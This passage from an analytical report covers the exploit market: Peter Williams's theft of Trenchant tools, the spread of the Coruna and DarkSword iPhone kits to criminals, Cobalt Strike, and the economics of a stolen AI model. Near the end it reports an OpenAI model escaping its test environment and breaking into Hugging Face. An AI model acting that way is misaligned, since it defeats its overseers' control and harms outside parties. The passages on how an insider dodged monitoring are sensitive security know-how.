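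Software makers have started to compete with brokers. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses, according to *Want to Make $2 Million Overnight?* (Truță, 2025). That is within the range a broker might pay, and the finder can talk about the work afterwards.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Court cases are the best evidence of what happens in this market, and the most detailed is the case against Peter Williams, a former executive at Trenchant. Trenchant is a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and its closest allies. Williams stole at least eight exploit components from it between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero, a broker based in St Petersburg. The main facts come from his guilty plea and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense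 Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). Much of the detail comes from court records reported in Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* (2026).

Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA. In April 2022 he opened an encrypted email account under the name John Taylor and offered Operation Zero an exploit. Prosecutors said he chose this broker because it paid the most. It is unclear whether the broker ever learned who he was.

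The contracts followed the market's usual pattern. The first was for $240,000, with further payments once the broker had confirmed that the exploit worked and whenever Williams updated it. Another included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. In December 2023 he signed a contract for $2 million, a tenth of the top price that Operation Zero had advertised that September. The last, in June 2025, was for $500,000, with $300,000 due at once and the rest in two instalments of $100,000. The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, and he received about $1.3 million.

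In October 2024 Trenchant learned, apparently from the FBI, that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager the same month. He had tried to strip out anything that pointed to himself or the company before sending the files, but *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that L3Harris recognised one component by company-specific data still in it. Williams kept selling even after he noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero.

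#### The controls he got around

Trenchant kept its exploits on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. This is a strong defence against outside hackers, but Williams was an insider with access to the network. He copied the files onto a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. The CIA had also failed to block copying to portable drives.

Limits on access did not stop him either, because he had "super user" rights that let him see all the data on the network, including every hacking tool. Those rights also let him see the activity logs, so he knew what the company's monitoring recorded. He later described to the FBI how someone could remove files without setting off an alert. Screening before hiring probably would not have helped, because he had spent years in a trusted intelligence job.

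Williams's seniority did the most damage after Trenchant learned it had a leak, because the company gave him oversight of its internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer on suspicion of working for another firm, and the company later fired the developer. Colleagues told the developer he was suspected of stealing Chrome exploits, but he said he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones. Prosecutors said Williams "stood idly by" while the developer took the blame, though Williams's lawyer maintained that the company had fired the man for real misconduct.

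The FBI, whose investigation he did not control, obtained his contracts with the broker and records of the cryptocurrency payments, and confronted him in August 2025. Weeks earlier he had told agents that the thief was most likely an insider who had copied the files to a phone or external drive, which was roughly how he had taken them himself. He had sent Operation Zero the last exploit days before that interview.

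Uren expects governments to ask for stricter personnel security instead of closing such firms down. That seems reasonable, but more background checks would not fix what failed at Trenchant. The company needed someone who did not answer to Williams to approve the removal of files, review his activity and run the inquiry. AI labs face the same problem with senior staff who can access model weights.

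Williams's brother told the court that Williams had been under financial pressure, but Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period, so money problems do not convincingly explain the thefts. Williams also described depression and burnout, but acknowledged that they had not caused his crimes. Insurance Journal (2025) reports a similar, earlier case in the industry, in which a former employee of the Israeli spyware company NSO Group allegedly stole source code and tried to sell it in 2018.

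#### What the theft cost

In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He had admitted that the theft cost his employer $35 million. Franceschi-Bicchierai attributes that figure to Trenchant, but Zetter traces it to an estimate Williams gave the FBI for just two of the eight tools. The company's evidence is sealed. Zetter reported that the court eventually ordered him to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. Even on the court's lower figure, he sold the tools for a small fraction of what they were worth to their owner, so a thief's asking price is a poor measure of the harm a theft can do.

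Harm to other people is harder to establish. Prosecutors said the tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices and that hackers had "likely" used them on numerous victims, but they named none. The defence replied that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that Williams had picked those least likely to do harm. *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (US Treasury, 2026) says that Operation Zero resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, but does not identify that user. *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) also links L3Harris to an iPhone hacking toolkit called Coruna. Warning the makers of the affected software would have been the quickest way to make the stolen exploits useless, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did so.

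### How often someone else finds the same flaw

A buyer who pays millions for a secret exploit runs the risk that someone else will soon find the same flaw. Two studies from 2017, well before AI could find such flaws, tried to measure that risk.

Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, used records of more than 200 exploits that a private group had developed over 14 years. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

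In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android phones and a widely used encryption library. They counted how often more than one person reported the same flaw, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year.

Much of the gap comes from what each study could observe. The second study covered a few popular programs that many people search for bounties, often with similar tools, so duplicates were likely. RAND's exploits came from skilled specialists who were probably looking for flaws that others would miss. RAND could also count a rediscovery only when it became public. If another intelligence agency had found the same flaw and kept quiet, RAND would not have counted it. The rate for a government stockpile could therefore be well above 5.7%, but the second study's rate is not a close estimate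 either, because flaws reported for bounties differ from those in such a stockpile.

#### A worked example

If others find a constant share *r* of the remaining secret flaws each year, a fraction (1 − *r*)^*t* of the original stockpile is still secret after *t* years.

| Found by others each year | Time until half the stockpile is found | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 11.8 years | 75% |
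| 15% | 4.3 years | 44% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 33% |
| 50% | 1 year | 3% |

The constant rate is a simplification. At 5.7% a year alone, flaws would last about 17 years on average, far longer than the 6.9 years RAND found. Exploits can also stop working when programmers happen to rewrite the faulty code, and some flaws are much easier to find than others.

Still, the example shows how much the rediscovery rate matters to the market. A seller might receive $10,000 a month for up to five years, with payments ending if someone else finds the flaw. If the chance of that is 5.7% a year, the seller can expect about $519,000 of the possible $600,000. At 50%, the expected total falls to $163,000.

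AI could raise the rate by adding searchers. If the models of twelve labs each independently found 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, together they would find 51% of it, as much as a single searcher would find in twelve years. But the labs' models are probably not independent, because they are trained on much of the same public code and may well find the same mistakes. A twelfth model would then add little to the first eleven, and the combined rate would be lower than 51%.

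Similarity has the opposite effect on a stockpile built with AI. If one model found a flaw, the next can probably find it too, so such a stockpile could disappear faster than the example suggests. Flaws that only an exceptional human researcher can find might last for years, in which case an average rate would describe neither group well.

#### The evidence from 2026

There are some signs that different searchers find the same flaws. zkSecurity, a security research firm, reports that bounty programmes are filling with duplicates, along with valuable findings and worthless AI-generated reports. Mythos Preview made only one new finding in curl's heavily scanned code, which also fits this pattern. But GPT-6 Astra found zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, so a better model can still find more. None of this gives a rate to compare with the 2017 estimates. IT Brief New Zealand published a plausible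 argument that AI shortens the useful life of a secret flaw, but it gave no data.

The evidence on prices is no better. Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that discovery cannot have become cheap if brokers will pay up to $9 million for a zero-click phone exploit. But Crowdfense was already advertising $9 million in 2024, before the models in question existed, so we can't infer the models' effect on the market from that figure. Vlcek also writes for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws. Vlcek's price argument is stronger for phones specifically, because an attacker needs a chain of exploits that defeats several layers of protection, and a model that finds many ordinary flaws may still be unable to build one.

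In *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), Margin Research uses "half-day" for a new kind of zero-day that has come with AI. The firm expects the supply to swing quickly between glut and shortage, depending partly on what the best open models can do. It points to a steep rise in reported vulnerabilities in almost every major operating system, but acknowledges that many would be of no practical use to an attacker.

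Prices could move either way. An exploit that lasts a few months is worth less to its buyer than one that lasts years, but the buyer has to replace it more often. If software makers use AI to remove flaws faster than finders can turn them into working exploit chains, the remaining chains could become more expensive. Whichever way prices move, a stolen stockpile would lose its value sooner, and access to a model that can keep producing new exploits would become more attractive to a thief or a broker.

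### Attempts to restrain the market

Governments have tried to control who can buy exploits, with modest results. The oldest measure is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries agree on which military and dual-use goods should require an export license. In 2013 they added systems specially designed to create, deliver or control "intrusion software", along with some of the technology for developing it. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing flaws across borders to get them fixed, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

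Licensing gives a government some power over companies that operate openly. Italy, for example, withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But licensing does nothing about someone like Williams, who sent his files secretly and would never have applied for a licence. Each member also enforces the controls through its own laws, and Russia, where Operation Zero is based, is a member. The wording also fits AI poorly, because a general-purpose model that can write exploits is not specially designed for intrusion, even if it outperforms a product that is.

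Sanctions can reach foreign brokers directly. On the day of Williams's sentence, 24 February 2026, the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. One was a second broker, Advance Security Solutions, which operates in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. Another was Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot cybercrime gang who had worked with Operation Zero. The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools* notes that the Treasury did not explain what that work involved, so his inclusion does not prove that the gang received the stolen tools. The State Department also sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an Emirati company he controls, using a law against the theft of American trade secrets for the first time.

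The sanctions freeze any assets within American jurisdiction and generally prohibit Americans from doing business with those listed. They will probably discourage some researchers from selling their own work to Operation Zero. They are less likely to stop the broker itself, which says it sells only to customers outside NATO and which paid Williams in cryptocurrency. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Zelenyuk had probably set up the Emirati company partly to get around existing sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

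The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, tries to influence the buyers instead. It brings together governments, companies and researchers to agree on responsible use of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 a group of governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice for how states oversee, buy and use these tools. Russia and China do not take part, so the code cannot deprive Operation Zero of its main customers. It could have more effect on firms like Trenchant, which depend on a few allied governments for their income. Those governments could refuse to buy from any supplier that lets one executive copy its exploits, see the logs and supervise the investigation, though the code does not require this.

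## How spies' tools reach criminals

Criminals could use Hacking Team's exploits because an intruder had published them. In 2025 a complete iPhone hacking toolkit called Coruna reached criminals with no known public leak, after at least two other groups had used it for spying. Google's researchers found all three groups using it, so the case gives a rare outside view of a spying tool changing hands.

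### Coruna's three known users

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), the kit contained 23 exploits arranged into five complete chains. The chains covered versions of Apple's iOS released from September 2019 to December 2023. A victim only had to open a web page. The kit then identified the phone and picked a chain that would work on it.

Google first captured parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it in highly targeted operations. Google has named neither the customer nor the company. That summer the same code appeared on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including shops and industrial suppliers, where it attacked only selected iPhone users from one area. Google attributes this campaign to UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group. By the end of the year UNC6691, a profit-seeking group operating from China, had put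 Coruna on a very large number of fake finance and cryptocurrency websites, where it attacked iPhone users regardless of their location.

One of the exploits turned up at all three stages. It relied on a flaw in the iPhone's web browser that Apple had fixed on 22 January 2024.

| When Google saw it | User | Targets | Time since Apple's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Surveillance company's customer | Chosen individuals | 13 months |
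| Summer 2025 | Suspected Russian espionage group | Selected visitors to Ukrainian websites | 17 to 19 months |
| End of 2025 | Profit-seeking group in China | Any iPhone visitor | 23 months |

Other flaws in the kit were much older. Apple had fixed two of them in iOS 14.2, released in November 2020, five years before the scam websites appeared. Coruna was still in use in October 2026, when *DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) described a criminal group that bought web traffic and used the kit on visitors with older iPhones. By then, a fix for the browser flaw had been available for 33 months.

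An old exploit keeps more of its value for a thief than for a spy. A spy usually wants a particular person's phone, and the exploit is useless if that person has installed the update that fixes the flaw. A thief can attack everyone who visits a website and rob the few who haven't updated. This probably helps explain why Coruna's users became less selective as its exploits aged.

The criminals seem to have written little of the code they used. Google found that the exploits came with extensive documentation in native English, while the program that ran after the break-in logged its progress in Chinese. That program searched the phone for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account", which Google would not expect from a surveillance vendor. Some of the comments in its code looked as though a language model had written them.

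### How the kit changed hands, and who built it

Google does not know how Coruna passed from one user to the next. It thinks the case suggests an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits, but theft or an unreported leak would also explain it. It seems less likely that someone captured Coruna from a target, which is how Symantec thought Buckeye got its NSA tools. The criminals once put a debug version online by mistake, exposing the developers' internal names for the exploits. Developers use such versions for testing and would not normally send them to a target, so the criminals' supplier probably had access to the developers' files.

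The kit's origin is disputed. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) concludes that a state almost certainly built it, "very likely" the United States, and that someone then leaked or stole it and resold it. iVerify sells phone security software and had been tracking the kit for weeks before Google's announcement. The summary gives almost no evidence for the American origin beyond the quality of the work, and its table of key facts states that origin without the "very likely".

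TechCrunch's evidence is more specific. Two former L3Harris employees told Franceschi-Bicchierai that Trenchant, the company's exploit business, had developed at least part of Coruna. One said that Coruna was the name of an internal component and that many of the technical details Google had published were familiar. Both were in a position to know, but they spoke anonymously and no published documents confirm their account. Several of the exploits are named after birds, as was Condor, which an Australian firm that later became part of Trenchant supplied to the FBI in 2016, according to the Washington Post. Bird names are common, so this is only weak evidence of a link to Trenchant.

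The best technical evidence comes from Kaspersky's *Coruna*, which compares the kit with the code from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. Two of the flaws appeared in both, which alone would prove little because the details had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. But Kaspersky found that Coruna's exploit for the two flaws was an updated version of the Triangulation one, and that all five of the kit's exploits for the core of the operating system shared a common base. Kaspersky (2026) later said it was confident that the same author had written these exploits for both campaigns.

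This makes it unlikely that a criminal or a broker assembled Coruna from unrelated parts. It does not identify the author, and Kaspersky names no one. Russia's security service blamed Triangulation on the United States in 2023 but published no technical evidence. An American, British or Australian developer could equally have written the English notes.

The evidence makes Trenchant a plausible source for at least part of the kit. Peter Williams was selling Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker during the same period, which makes him a natural suspect, but no public evidence shows that Coruna was among the tools he sold. Even proof of who wrote the kit would not show how it reached the surveillance company's customer, or whether that customer bought it second-hand.

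### DarkSword and the skill of its users

A second iPhone toolkit, DarkSword, spread among spies while some of the iOS flaws it exploited were still unpatched. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) found several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups using it from November 2025. DarkSword combined six flaws, three of which attackers had exploited as zero-days, and worked on a narrower range of iOS versions than Coruna did. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed them all by the release of iOS 26.3.

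Google described three of the users in detail. All three seem to have adapted the same code supplied by DarkSword's developers.

- UNC6748, which attacked people in Saudi Arabia, used versions that chose the wrong exploit for some phones. One took no account of an iOS release that was already two months old.
- PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, used the kit in Turkey and supplied a customer who used it in Malaysia. It encrypted the exploits on their way to the victim, disguised more of the code and matched exploits to phones correctly.
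- UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, also matched them correctly. But its version did not cover the newest iOS release that the other two could attack, and the group left explanatory comments and detailed logging in the program that collected victims' data. A comment in Russian suggests that it did not know whether one step was still necessary.

None of the three needed to understand the whole kit to break into phones with it. Unlike a group that writes its own exploits, a buyer can copy a step without knowing what it is for. The differences in skill mostly affected how many phones the kit worked on and how easily researchers could study it.

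However, the developers may have made some of the mistakes. Google suggests that UNC6748 may have received an early version whose errors the developers later corrected. The comparison also includes only users whom Google caught, so it may leave out more careful buyers.

DarkSword's buyers received a nearly finished product rather than a single exploit, and even the least careful of them had exploits for unpatched flaws. It was also sold to several customers at once, which shows that not every buyer gets the exclusivity that governments usually demand.

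### Criminals take up both kits

DarkSword became available to anyone in March 2026. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) says a newer version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week of Google's report. Criminal groups could adapt it. In one case, a variant began infecting a phone when an Instagram ad loaded while its owner was scrolling.

The criminals' main contribution has been finding victims in bulk. DeadTag, the operation that Helme investigated, buys expired web addresses that once belonged to advertising and analytics services. Thousands of websites still load code from those addresses, so DeadTag can control part of each page without hacking anything, and it sells the visitors to any buyer. Helme's team found more than 660 such addresses and estimated that the affected sites receive 135 million visits a month. Most of the traffic goes to ordinary scams,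 but one group of buyers sends iPhone users to a fake prediction-market page that attacks older phones with Coruna and newer ones with DarkSword. Nobody has published how many phones the group has infected.

Another operation, MoldyRoost, buys the ads itself. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked it to more than 480 advertising domains between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. Its operators built a system that chooses a kit for each phone and records which advertising campaign brought in each stolen cryptocurrency wallet, but they did not write Coruna or DarkSword. Their code also refers to two other kits, one for iPhones that fall between the ranges Coruna and DarkSword cover and another for phones already patched against DarkSword. The files Roshan and Stein found did not include the exploits for these two kits, so it is unclear how well either works.

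By November 2026, criminals with one of the two leaked kits accounted for about 75% of the spyware infections that iVerify detected (Smalley, 2026, *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*). The company found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans of consumers' phones and 0.7 per 1,000 at businesses, and it attributes the lower business rate to enforced updates and other controls. People who scan their phones may already suspect something, so these rates could be well above those for iPhone owners in general. The 75% share also depends partly on which spyware iVerify can detect.

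Tools can also travel from criminals back to spies. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) describes a campaign that the French security company Sekoia discovered in October and attributes to APT29, a Russian state group. The attackers used DarkSword's exploits months after Apple had fixed the flaws. A state group may have good reason to use a public tool, since it is free and having many other users makes an attack harder to trace.

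### Cobalt Strike, a legitimate product that criminals copied

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that was never secret. Security firms buy it to imitate an intruder on a client's network, with the client's permission. After breaking into one computer, they use Cobalt Strike to control that machine and try to reach others. Raphael Mudge, an American security specialist, released it in 2012, and the software company Fortra now sells it. It does not depend on any particular flaw, so no patch can make it obsolete.

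Fortra vets customers before it sells them a Cobalt Strike licence. This stops criminals from buying the software under their real names, but it cannot stop anyone from copying it once a legitimate customer has it. Criminals obtained copies, removed the licence check and shared the "cracked" versions. One leaked copy could supply any number of groups, so Fortra would have had to prevent every leak. Microsoft said in April 2023 that it had linked more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries to cracked copies. State hackers also used Cobalt Strike, including the Russian group behind the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020.

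In 2022 Google published rules for detecting 34 versions of Cobalt Strike and noted that criminals' copies were usually at least one release behind the version Fortra was selling. Security teams could therefore block the old versions without disrupting paying customers.

In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an information-sharing group for healthcare organisations, obtained an American court order, partly on copyright grounds, that let them disrupt servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Britain's National Crime Agency then led an international operation in June 2024. According to Europol, the EU's police agency, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. Such operations are possible because anyone using Cobalt Strike needs a server to control the infected computers, and investigators can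 often find that server from outside.

In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike it observed had fallen by 80% over two years. It also said that servers were now taken down in less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. This is probably real progress, but the count is Fortra's own, and it would also have fallen if criminals had hidden their servers better. Some criminals had also moved to other tools. Microsoft reported in 2022 that attackers were adopting Sliver, a free alternative whose code anyone can download. The number of unauthorised copies could therefore have fallen much faster than the number of attacks.

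### How long the spread takes

The time from a tool's first known use by spies to its first known use for profit varies from months to years.

| Tool | First known use for spying | First known use for profit | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | 2012 at the latest | May 2017, in WannaCry | About 5 years or more |
| Coruna | 2023 at the latest, for the exploit shared with Triangulation | End of 2025 | At least 2 years |
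| DarkSword | November 2025 | Between March and October 2026 | 4 to 11 months |

These intervals are not strictly comparable. State hackers created WannaCry to raise money, and Coruna's interval would start in February 2025 if measured from Google's first sighting of the kit itself. The dates also depend on when researchers noticed each use. DarkSword's developers may have had customers long before November 2025, and criminals may have used Coruna before anyone detected it.

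Once a tool becomes public, the time until criminals use it varies much less, from almost none for Hacking Team's first Flash exploit to months for DarkSword. Most of the delay in the table came while a few holders kept the tool to themselves. Coruna shows that a tool can also reach criminals through private channels, though apparently more slowly.

Spies' tools seem to reach criminals faster when they come with supporting software. Coruna and DarkSword came with most of theirs, but EternalBlue did not. Criminals also already had a way to profit from Coruna and DarkSword, because traffic sellers could supply victims and there was cryptocurrency to steal.

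Patches protect everyone who installs them, but they also give an exploit's owner less reason to guard it. A government might pay millions for a secret way into current iPhones but very little for one that works only on outdated models. Once a patch has lowered an exploit's value, the owner loses less by reselling it to a buyer willing to target old phones. Coruna's history fits this explanation, although nobody has documented such a sale.

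The most direct way to shorten an old exploit's useful life is to reduce the number of vulnerable devices. On 30 November 2026, WhatsApp announced it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update over the coming weeks, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026). WhatsApp did not name the malware behind the decision, but the description fits Coruna and DarkSword. The requirement could get many people to update who have ignored Apple's reminders for years. If it works, criminals with the two kits will need newer exploits, which cost more and are harder to find.

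### Tools that never spread

All of these cases came to light because a tool spread and someone noticed. If an agency used an exploit for ten years and then retired it, researchers would have nothing to find. The public record doesn't show whether the three famous leaks are three out of ten tools or three out of a thousand, so it is a poor guide to how likely a given tool is to spread, though a better guide to what happens afterwards.

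iVerify offers the nearest thing to a total, saying that about half a dozen toolkits for taking over iPhones are on the second-hand market at any time. It does not explain how it knows. If the figure is roughly right, most of those toolkits have not led to mass attacks that anyone has reported, and Coruna and DarkSword are exceptions.

The same problem affects the time intervals. A tool that spies first used in 2024 can appear in the table only if it has already spread, so recent entries will tend to have short intervals. DarkSword's short interval could mean that tools now reach criminals sooner, or only that slower tools from the same period have not reached them yet. The record is also biased in the other direction, because quiet users are hard to detect. A criminal group that used a stolen exploit on a few wealthy victims might never appear in it.

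## Where the comparison with leaked exploits holds and where it fails

EternalBlue, Coruna and DarkSword each relied on particular flaws, and became less useful as people installed the fixes. A stolen AI model could look for new flaws after the old ones were patched, but running it would require far more hardware than running an exploit.

### What a thief would get

An article in Vice objected to comparing leaked exploits with stolen missiles, because anyone can send an exploit as a text file and a software maker can fix the flaw it relies on. Model weights are also easy to copy, despite their very large file size, but no patch can disable them.

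A model also supplies some of the skill that an exploit's user would otherwise need. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits released in 2003, raised similar fears that amateurs would get professional weapons. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) points out that with Metasploit, someone still had to write each exploit, choose a target and run the attack. A capable model can do part of each job. This matters because the work beyond the exploit itself seems to have held criminals back after the EternalBlue leak.

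Using a model in an attack doesn't give the target a copy of it, because the weights can stay on the attacker's own servers. Buckeye, by contrast, probably rebuilt NSA tools from an attack it had recorded. A target might capture an exploit that the model wrote, but the model could write others.

Someone who steals a closed model also escapes the developer's monitoring, but gets no updates and has to provide the hardware and staff to run it.

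### Whether a stolen model goes out of date

Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons are transitory, meaning they can cause harm only for a limited time. How long they last depends on the flaw they exploit, the attacker's access to the target, the payload (the part of the program that does the damage), and who is attacking and defending. Smeets concludes that transience favours great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing expired weapons.

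An exploit can keep working for some time after it is used. Hall and Rowe note in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that the target must detect the attack, find the flaw and work out how the exploit works. Someone then has to write a patch and get it installed. Coruna was still useful to criminals almost three years after Apple had fixed the browser flaw it exploited.

Stolen weights can lose value, though they are not transitory in Smeets's sense. As software makers check their code with similar models, the stolen model will have fewer flaws left to find. It will also fall behind newer models. If AISI's more recent growth rate continued, in a year a model stolen today would have about a sixth of the leading model's time horizon. The loss would matter most against well-defended targets, since the model could still break into an old server that nobody updates as easily as before.

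Cobalt Strike is a closer precedent than EternalBlue because no patch can make it obsolete. Google's security firm Mandiant saw it in more than a quarter of investigations in 2021 and in 2% in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Better detection, police action and newer alternatives may all have contributed. A tool can therefore fall largely out of use without a patch, though in this case it took years.

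A leaked model could weaken the advantage that Smeets says great powers have, since a smaller state or a criminal group could use it to replace exploits as they expired. It could also make attackers less cautious about using exploits, because an agency that could replace one in days would have less reason to save it. Smeets suggests that the short life of cyberweapons may help explain why states use them less than espionage tools. But searching for flaws takes computing power, and great powers have more of that too. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the Washington policy institute IAPS, predicts that states with enough computing power will find flaws in a target's software on demand instead of keeping a stockpile of exploits.

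### What it costs to run a stolen model

Frontier labs generally do not publish the size of their closed models, so any estimate of the cost starts from a guess. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The table shows Kimi K2 and a model five times its size. The estimates are based on the assumptions that each parameter takes up one byte and that the thief rents Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, for $3 an hour per chip.

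| | 1 trillion parameters | 5 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 1 terabyte | 5 terabytes |
| Chips needed, in servers of eight | 8 | 40 |
| Rent per month | $17,500 | $88,000 |
| Rent per year | $210,000 | $1.05 million |

An established ransomware group could afford to run either model, but most lone hackers could not. The $2 million that Operation Zero agreed to pay Peter Williams in one of their contracts would rent the 40 chips for almost two years. A ransomware group would also need people who can run a model across several servers, and a hosting company that does little to check what its customers are doing.

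Running a stolen model would often cost more than paying for legitimate access. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, but renting 40 chips for that long would cost about $1,850. A lab can charge less because its servers handle many requests at once, whereas a thief pays for the chips even when they are mostly idle. If OpenAI's model were the larger size in the table, the thief would have to run about 11 attacks at once to bring the cost of each down to $168.

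The hardware needed to run a stolen model would limit how many groups could host it, which gives a thief a reason to sell access to others. Many more groups could then use the model. A criminal service would have to advertise to customers and keep its servers online, so the police would have a better chance of finding it than of finding a copied exploit.

The cost would hardly matter to a state. At the same rent, 10,000 chips would cost about $263 million a year and could run 250 copies of the larger model. A state could also get more out of each copy by letting it use more tokens. According to IAPS, AISI found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated attacks by up to 59%.

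Many criminals would have little reason to steal a frontier model. IAPS estimates that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Claude Opus 4.6, and a full-length cyber range run with an Opus model cost about 70 times as much as one with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A frontier model is worth the extra money only for targets that a cheaper model can't break into.

### Whether skill and organisation matter more

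James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA in July 2026, argued that Mythos would change less than most people feared. He thought that leading cyber powers such as Russia, China and the United States had probably had similar abilities for years, at greater expense, and that the best criminal groups, mostly Russian-speaking, were skilled enough without it. Both already succeeded so often that cheaper attacks would add little to the losses. Lewis expected Mythos to mainly benefit weaker states and criminals who lacked the resources to find and exploit flaws themselves.

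The claim about leading states is plausible, but Lewis offers no evidence that they could find flaws anywhere near as fast as a model, and the NSA took nearly a year to develop EternalBlue. A high success rate is also weak evidence of how many more targets an attacker would choose if each one took less effort.

Research on military hacking supports Lewis's broader point that exploits are only part of the work. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides a cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and considers people the most important. More than 40 states have set up military cyber commands, which need lawyers, planners and analysts who know the target country, as well as programmers. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, said that "persistence and focus" would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days.

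Sabotaging physical equipment is harder still. Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* explains that the United States and Israel built a replica of an Iranian nuclear plant to test the Stuxnet worm before it damaged the centrifuges there. They needed nuclear experts as well as hackers. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* uses the same operation to argue that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure, and that who has the advantage depends heavily on organisational ability. In a later ISSF response, Slayton treated this balance as specific to each pair of opponents rather than a feature of cyberspace as a whole. A leaked model could therefore give a criminal an advantage over a school but make little difference between two intelligence agencies.

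Lennart Maschmeyer, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective. Maschmeyer considers current models weak at the creativity and deception that a serious attack requires, but well suited to the fast, accurate detection that defenders need. The article's main example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's AI agents detected it "almost instantly", but the article also reports 17,600 actions over four days, so it is unclear how much the model had done before anyone noticed. GPT-6 Astra's lack of progress on Irregular's evasion tests is better evidence for Maschmeyer's view.

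#### What cheaper attacks change

These arguments mostly concern states with a specific target and a political aim, but many criminals don't care which organisation they break into. Ezra and Zhang, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that small organisations used to escape hands-on attacks because they weren't worth a skilled person's time. This protection disappears as AI reduces the need for that time.

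GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet, observed a campaign that fits this argument. On 31 August 2026 one attacker, probably Russian-speaking, began attacking a print-management product with hundreds of AI agents running on an open-weight DeepSeek model. The agents went from an empty workspace to the first real break-in in less than four hours, and eventually got into at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. Almost half of the compromised systems were in education.

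The campaign also showed some of the limits that the sceptics describe. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the network at only 12 of the organisations, about 3%, although the attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in. The agents also attacked victims in some of the countries they had instructions to avoid. A criminal looking for easy victims could tolerate such mistakes, though they would alarm a spy service.

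The more alarming forecasts concern critical infrastructure. In April 2026 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, that such models would make it much easier for non-state groups to take down power plants and water systems, because many of them go years without updates. Controlling the equipment takes more than getting into the system, as Stuxnet showed, but criminals can cause a shutdown without that control. The ransomware group that attacked the Colonial Pipeline reached the billing system and other business computers, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution.

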